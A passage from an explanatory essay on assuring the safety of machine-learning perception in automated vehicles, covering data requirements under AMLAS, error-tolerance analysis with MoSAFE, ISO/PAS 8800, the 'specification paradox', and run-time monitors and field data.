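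Some recalls clearly involve difficult conditions for sensors but do not reveal the type of insufficiency. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) covers one from another robotaxi company. Smoke might be missing from a system's training data, or it might block the sensors so completely that more data would not help. The fault might also lie in how the vehicle responds to poor visibility.

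To decide between such explanations, an investigator would need evidence from inside the company:

| Case | Open question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Why did the system never output "pedestrian"? | The labelling rule for people pushing bicycles, and the number of such people in the training data at night and away from crosswalks |
| Utility pole | Why was the damage score low? | Whether a model or a rule set the score, what it was meant to measure, and the scores of other poles |
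| School buses | Why did violations continue? | Logs of the later violations, separated into vehicles that never stopped and vehicles that set off too early |
| Construction zones | Did the system miss the signs and cones, or detect them and give them too little priority? | Detections recorded in each frame, and the planner's ranking of hazards |

An investigator would start with the logs, because they show whether the trained model gave a wrong output. In the flood case it did not, so the investigator could ignore the training data. If the logs of the Phoenix vehicles contain no detection of the ramp closure signs, the investigator would next examine the list of classes and the data requirements as they stood when Waymo trained the model, since the company may have corrected them after the events.

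The investigator would also need to replay the recorded sensor data through the old software, changing one thing at a time. Uber had the means to do this for the Tempe crash. A replay that kept the tracking history and changed nothing else would have shown whether the rule that discarded it caused the wrong path prediction by itself. A second replay, with only the class corrected to "pedestrian", would have shown how much the classifier contributed.

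## How far the specification can be completed

Several of the rules missing in these crashes and recalls are easy to state afterwards: a pedestrian may cross the road outside a crosswalk, and a vehicle should not drive on into deep water. Engineers have methods for finding and writing down such rules in advance. These make a specification more complete, but some argue that the specification of a learned component can never be complete enough.

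### Requirements for the data

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York. Developers end each stage by writing part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) ask for data requirements under four headings, which the BSI detector's requirements also follow.

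| Heading | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Camera positions like those on the vehicle | Training on aerial views of roads |
| Completeness | Images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights on rural roads and under street lights | Errors when the light changes |
| Accuracy | Each pedestrian's position marked at the point nearest the roadway | Labels too vague for a 50-centimetre limit on position |
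| Balance | Patient records from both sexes | A kidney-failure model trained on data that were 93.6% male |

Developers also have to give a written justification that the data requirements are sufficient. The completeness example shows why this is difficult, since its four kinds of light do not include the light inside a tunnel.

Practitioners find completeness hard to define. Six of the ten people interviewed by Heyn and colleagues said that criteria for the variety or completeness of data were missing. One asked how much of the data should come from dark, rainy and snowy conditions, and another asked whether a good measure of variety exists. The interviews show a need for better requirements, but they predate ISO/PAS 8800, so they can't show whether the new guidance meets that need.

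Trial data can partly answer the question about darkness. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, suggests collecting trial data and plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes with the number of training examples. Suppose a detector's error rate at night falls from 8% with 1,000 night images to 4% with 4,000. If every fourfold increase continues to halve the rate, the team needs 64,000 night images to reach 1%. But the team can draw such a curve only for conditions it has already listed.

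The National Academies suggest checking the list by having several teams write requirements independently and then compare them. The overlap gives a rough estimate of what is missing. If one team lists 40 conditions, another lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. This assumes that the teams overlook different things by chance. If both work where it rarely snows, both may forget snow, and the estimate will be too low.

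AMLAS also includes a way to test requirements before anyone trains a model. Engineers simulate a component that meets the requirements and observe how the whole system behaves. For the BSI detector, this simulation could expose the weakness of the 95% requirement, but only if someone thinks to concentrate all the misses on one sign.

### Properties instead of answers

A partial specification states a property that the outputs must have, without giving the right output for every input. For example, a small change in brightness should not change the label of a sign:

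f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every permitted change t

Engineers can write this property without defining a stop sign, and they can test it on unlabelled images. Other properties concern time. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) mentions checks on how far a detected object moves from one frame to the next. At 30 miles an hour and an assumed 30 frames a second, a vehicle travels about 45 centimetres between frames, so if a stop sign appears five metres closer in the next frame, the detection must be wrong in at least one of the two.

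A useless model can satisfy such properties. For example, a detector that never reports a sign gives the same answer at every brightness. In one AMLAS example, a bounding box may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Read literally, this rule allows a box around the head alone, and it does not cover pedestrians for whom the detector returns no box. A partial specification therefore has to be used alongside accuracy requirements.

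Engineers can sometimes prove a property mathematically instead of testing it. According to Burton and Herd, such proofs can cover all small changes to a particular image, but they do not scale well to large networks. The result also depends on which images the engineers choose.

### Human performance as a yardstick

A requirement that the label stay the same under small changes needs a limit on how large the changes may be, and that limit can be based on human performance. Hawkins and colleagues use a similar idea for cancer screening, where the required rates of correct and false alarms take into account what human experts achieve on the same task.

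The BSI use case lacks measurements of drivers, which a team could get by showing people pictures of signs with increasing artificial haze. Suppose people recognise 98% of the signs up to a haze level of 0.6, but only 80% at 0.8. The team could require that, up to 0.6, the detector's accuracy stays close to its accuracy on clear images, and that haze does not change its answer for an individual sign. With these invented figures, the BSI detector would fail, because it kept its required score only up to 0.5.

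This replaces an arbitrary limit with a measured one, but people and the detector can have the same error rate and still make different mistakes. People may miss 2% of signs because thick branches cover them, while a detector misses 2% that are in plain view, which other drivers will not expect. Comparing their results image by image would reveal the difference. Testing people on still pictures also underestimates how well they do when driving, because drivers see the sign grow larger as they approach and can slow down if they are unsure. The team also measures only the kinds of degradation it has thought of.

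### From a crash back to missed frames

Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a vehicle's behaviour to derive how many errors it can tolerate, which the methods above do not determine. Their error model, STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model), describes errors as sequences over time. Their method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), starts with a hazardous behaviour and works back through the vehicle's components to the error sequences that could cause it.

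In one case study, a vehicle with automatic speed control approaches a stationary car at 15 metres per second. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop five metres behind the car after 15 seconds. The hazardous behaviour is an interruption of braking, during which the vehicle may accelerate at 1 m/s². After the interruption, it can brake at up to 8 m/s².

The analysis first finds the shortest interruption that could cause a collision. If the interruption begins at speed v and lasts τ seconds, the vehicle starts v²/2 + 5 metres from the car, travels vτ + τ²/2 metres, and then needs (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop. It just touches the car if

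v²/2 + 5 − vτ − τ²/2 = (v + τ)²/16

The smallest τ that satisfies this equation is 1.97 seconds, which occurs at a speed of about 2.5 metres per second. The vehicle is therefore most sensitive to an interruption when it has almost stopped, about eight metres from the car. Longer interruptions can cause worse crashes. The table uses the severity classes of ISO 26262, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (the most severe).

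| Severity | Impact speed | Total interruption that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 seconds or more |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | More than 2.29 seconds |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | More than 2.76 seconds |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 m/s | More than 3.57 seconds |

Next comes the planning software. In any time step in which it receives no obstacle, it does not brake. Before it comes the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame and bridges short gaps in detection. The tracker can remove misses but never adds any. At ten frames a second, the approach lasts 150 frames, so fewer than 19 missed detections cannot cause a collision. (This simple version assumes perfect measurements of speed and distance, and no reaction delay.)

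The requirement for the detector becomes a limit on how often it misses 19 or more of the 150 frames. This limit distinguishes between detectors that have the same per-frame score. A detector that misses 5% of frames independently reaches 19 misses in about one approach in 5,000, while one that detects 19 cars perfectly and never detects the twentieth reaches 19 misses in one approach in 20. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also modelled a vehicle that fails to yield at a junction with a stop sign, so the method is not restricted to stationary cars.

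The analysis was checked on a real driving system in a detailed simulator. After being adjusted to that system, the model predicted that 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. Between 23 and 27 consecutive detections were then deleted at the worst moment, and each case was run 100 times. There were no collisions with 23 missed frames, collisions in 17% of runs with 24, and collisions in every run with 27. The prediction was cautious mainly because the model assumed harder acceleration during the interruption than occurred.

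Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example safety argument uses the simulated threshold of 24 frames instead of the predicted 16. The analysis supports tolerating the first 16 missed frames, so the case for tolerating the next seven depends on the simulation alone. A hundred runs without a collision are also compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

MoSAFE's analysis goes no further than the neural network, for which it sets a limit on errors. The team then has to show by testing that the network stays within that limit. Suppose that a vehicle approaches a stationary car once per kilometre and may cause one such crash per million kilometres. If every dangerous sequence counts as a crash, the detector may produce a dangerous sequence in at most one approach in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million independent approaches without a dangerous sequence. The backward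 analysis also does not suit systems made mainly of neural networks, because engineers cannot interpret the signals that pass between the parts.

### Complete safety cases and early uses of ISO/PAS 8800

Few complete safety cases for learned components are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the single learned component in SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. The researchers also published the software, and believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers. They restricted SMIRK to a minimal operational design domain (ODD), yet the safety case rests on 34 pieces of evidence, such as requirements, datasets and test results.

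The work exposed decisions that might otherwise have stayed hidden. For instance, the score for choosing between candidate models contained essential trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it. Members also needed training to understand the measures for object detection. The main technical weakness was in the negative examples, the images of things that are not pedestrians. A simulator lacks many of the objects on a real street that a detector could mistake for a person, because it contains only what someone has modelled.

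SMIRK shows that a team can complete AMLAS, but one project in a simulator can't show that the method makes vehicles safer. The work AMLAS requires may also be an obstacle for larger systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports a lack of tools for automating AMLAS tasks such as managing evidence.

Engineers have begun to apply ISO/PAS 8800 as well. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a component that estimates how much charge remains in a battery. The analysis also uses ISO 26262 but leaves out ISO 21448, because the system has no complex sensors. A battery estimate is much easier to specify than a stop sign, since engineers can measure the charge and state the permitted error as a number. Abbaspour and colleagues apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a motorway driving function. They note that it recommends deriving requirements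 partly from insufficiencies found during operation, so the specification continues to grow after release.

Other papers identify gaps in the guidance. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 defines what developers must achieve but not how to verify or quantify it. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component. The paper argues that they have not done so for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions but may ask a person to take over. MoSAFE does part of this translation, one scenario at a time. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) judges the solutions available under ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 to be incomplete for language models in vehicles.

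### The specification paradox

A more basic objection is that a complete specification would make learning unnecessary. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, a talk based on his paper with Herd, calls the problem the "specification paradox". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers use machine learning because nobody can write down the right output for every input.
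2. To claim that the trained model is safe, they need a specification of safe behaviour to compare it with.
3. Where they could not write the specification, they use data in its place.
4. The safety claim therefore rests partly on data that stand in for something nobody could write, and test data from the same source have the same gaps.

The first two premises use "specification" in slightly different senses. Nobody can write a rule that turns pixels into the label "stop sign", but people can judge whether a photograph is labelled correctly and state that the vehicle must stop at the sign. Engineers can therefore check a model without having a rule that could replace it, so the argument does not prove that safety claims about learned components are impossible.

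People can judge only a limited number of images, but the claim covers every image in the ODD. The National Academies describe the data as a specification that will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on assuming that an input between two training examples produces an output between their labels. This assumption is weakest for rare events, which have few examples. Hawkins and colleagues similarly argue that developers find it attractive to leave requirements implicit in the data, but still need concrete requirements for rare events such as accidents.

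### Simpler properties and narrower domains

Burton suggests simplifying the task, since a vehicle that avoids every obstacle does not have to recognise pedestrians to be safe. This would remove the argument over who counts as a pedestrian, but engineers would still have to define which obstacles matter, and the case of Waymo's utility pole shows how that can go wrong. The vehicle also needs to know an object's type to predict its movement. Avoiding obstacles is not enough for stop signs either, because the vehicle must recognise what a sign beside the road means in order to obey it, even though the sign is not an obstacle.

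Engineers can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD) until they understand it well enough. This has worked for small problems. Burton and Herd cite an earlier safety case that was convincing because both the function and the learning method were simple. A vehicle on public roads, however, needs a way to detect when it has left the ODD. Suppose the developers exclude snow, 2% of the vehicle's route is snowy, and its weather detector recognises 95% of that snow. The vehicle will still drive one mile in every 1,000 in undetected snow, where nobody has shown it to be safe.

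If the weather detector is learned, its developers need examples of all the ways the vehicle could leave the domain. They have to specify what lies outside the domain as well as what lies inside, which brings back the original problem. A thermometer or a weather forecast would help because it does not depend on the same camera. Even a perfect boundary would not exclude everything new, since an unfamiliar type of vehicle can appear on a permitted road on a sunny day.

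### Monitors and field data

A run-time monitor watches the system while it operates and can trigger a safe response, such as slowing down. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a system against formal specifications, and claims that it can detect failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Such a monitor can enforce properties that engineers have managed to write, for instance that a sign should not vanish from one frame to the next. But this check cannot catch a sign that the detector never reports, because there are no detections of it to compare between frames.

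Novelty detectors are meant to fill that gap by flagging inputs that differ from the training data. The National Academies explain that these detectors will also miss some novel inputs, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If colour and outline are enough to separate the signs in the training data, the network may represent a hand-held STOP board in the same way as some other round sign, and the detector will not flag it. Testing is difficult too, because developers who have collected novel inputs usually want to train on them, after which they are no longer novel. Developers can hold some back for testing, but nobody can check before deployment whether those resemble the novel inputs the system will encounter.

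The benefit of a monitor also depends on when it fails. Suppose a sign detector misses 2% of signs and a monitor catches 90% of the misses. If the monitor works equally well in all conditions, 0.2% of signs go unnoticed. But if all the misses occur in fog, where the monitor catches only 30%, 1.4% of signs go unnoticed. An independent source such as a map is therefore more useful than a second check on the same image. The people Heyn and colleagues interviewed also reported practical obstacles. They did not know which confidence score would show that a classification was correct, suppliers did not reveal how their models worked, and vehicle computers had little spare capacity.

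When a system detects that it is uncertain, it can respond without identifying the object. If the vehicle can't identify something 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and try again from closer. This requires accurate uncertainty estimates, which neural networks often fail to produce on unfamiliar inputs.

Remaining gaps may show up when the system is in use. The National Academies say that systems in open environments need an "outer loop", in which developers detect new situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. Field data can reveal conditions that the requirements did not cover, so this is the most direct way to address the paradox. However, someone encounters the gap before the developers know about it. A vehicle that misses a stop sign at an empty junction may record nothing unusual, so developers need a second source, such as a map or passenger reports, to find the error.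 Retraining can then make the system worse in other situations, and Burton and Herd ask developers to demonstrate that it has not.

Field data can also show roughly how much is still unknown. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 50 kinds of event have occurred exactly once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, about 50 / 10,000 = 0.5% of future unusual events will be of a kind the fleet has never recorded. The rule assumes that the roads stay the same, so it would not have predicted the arrival of electric scooters.
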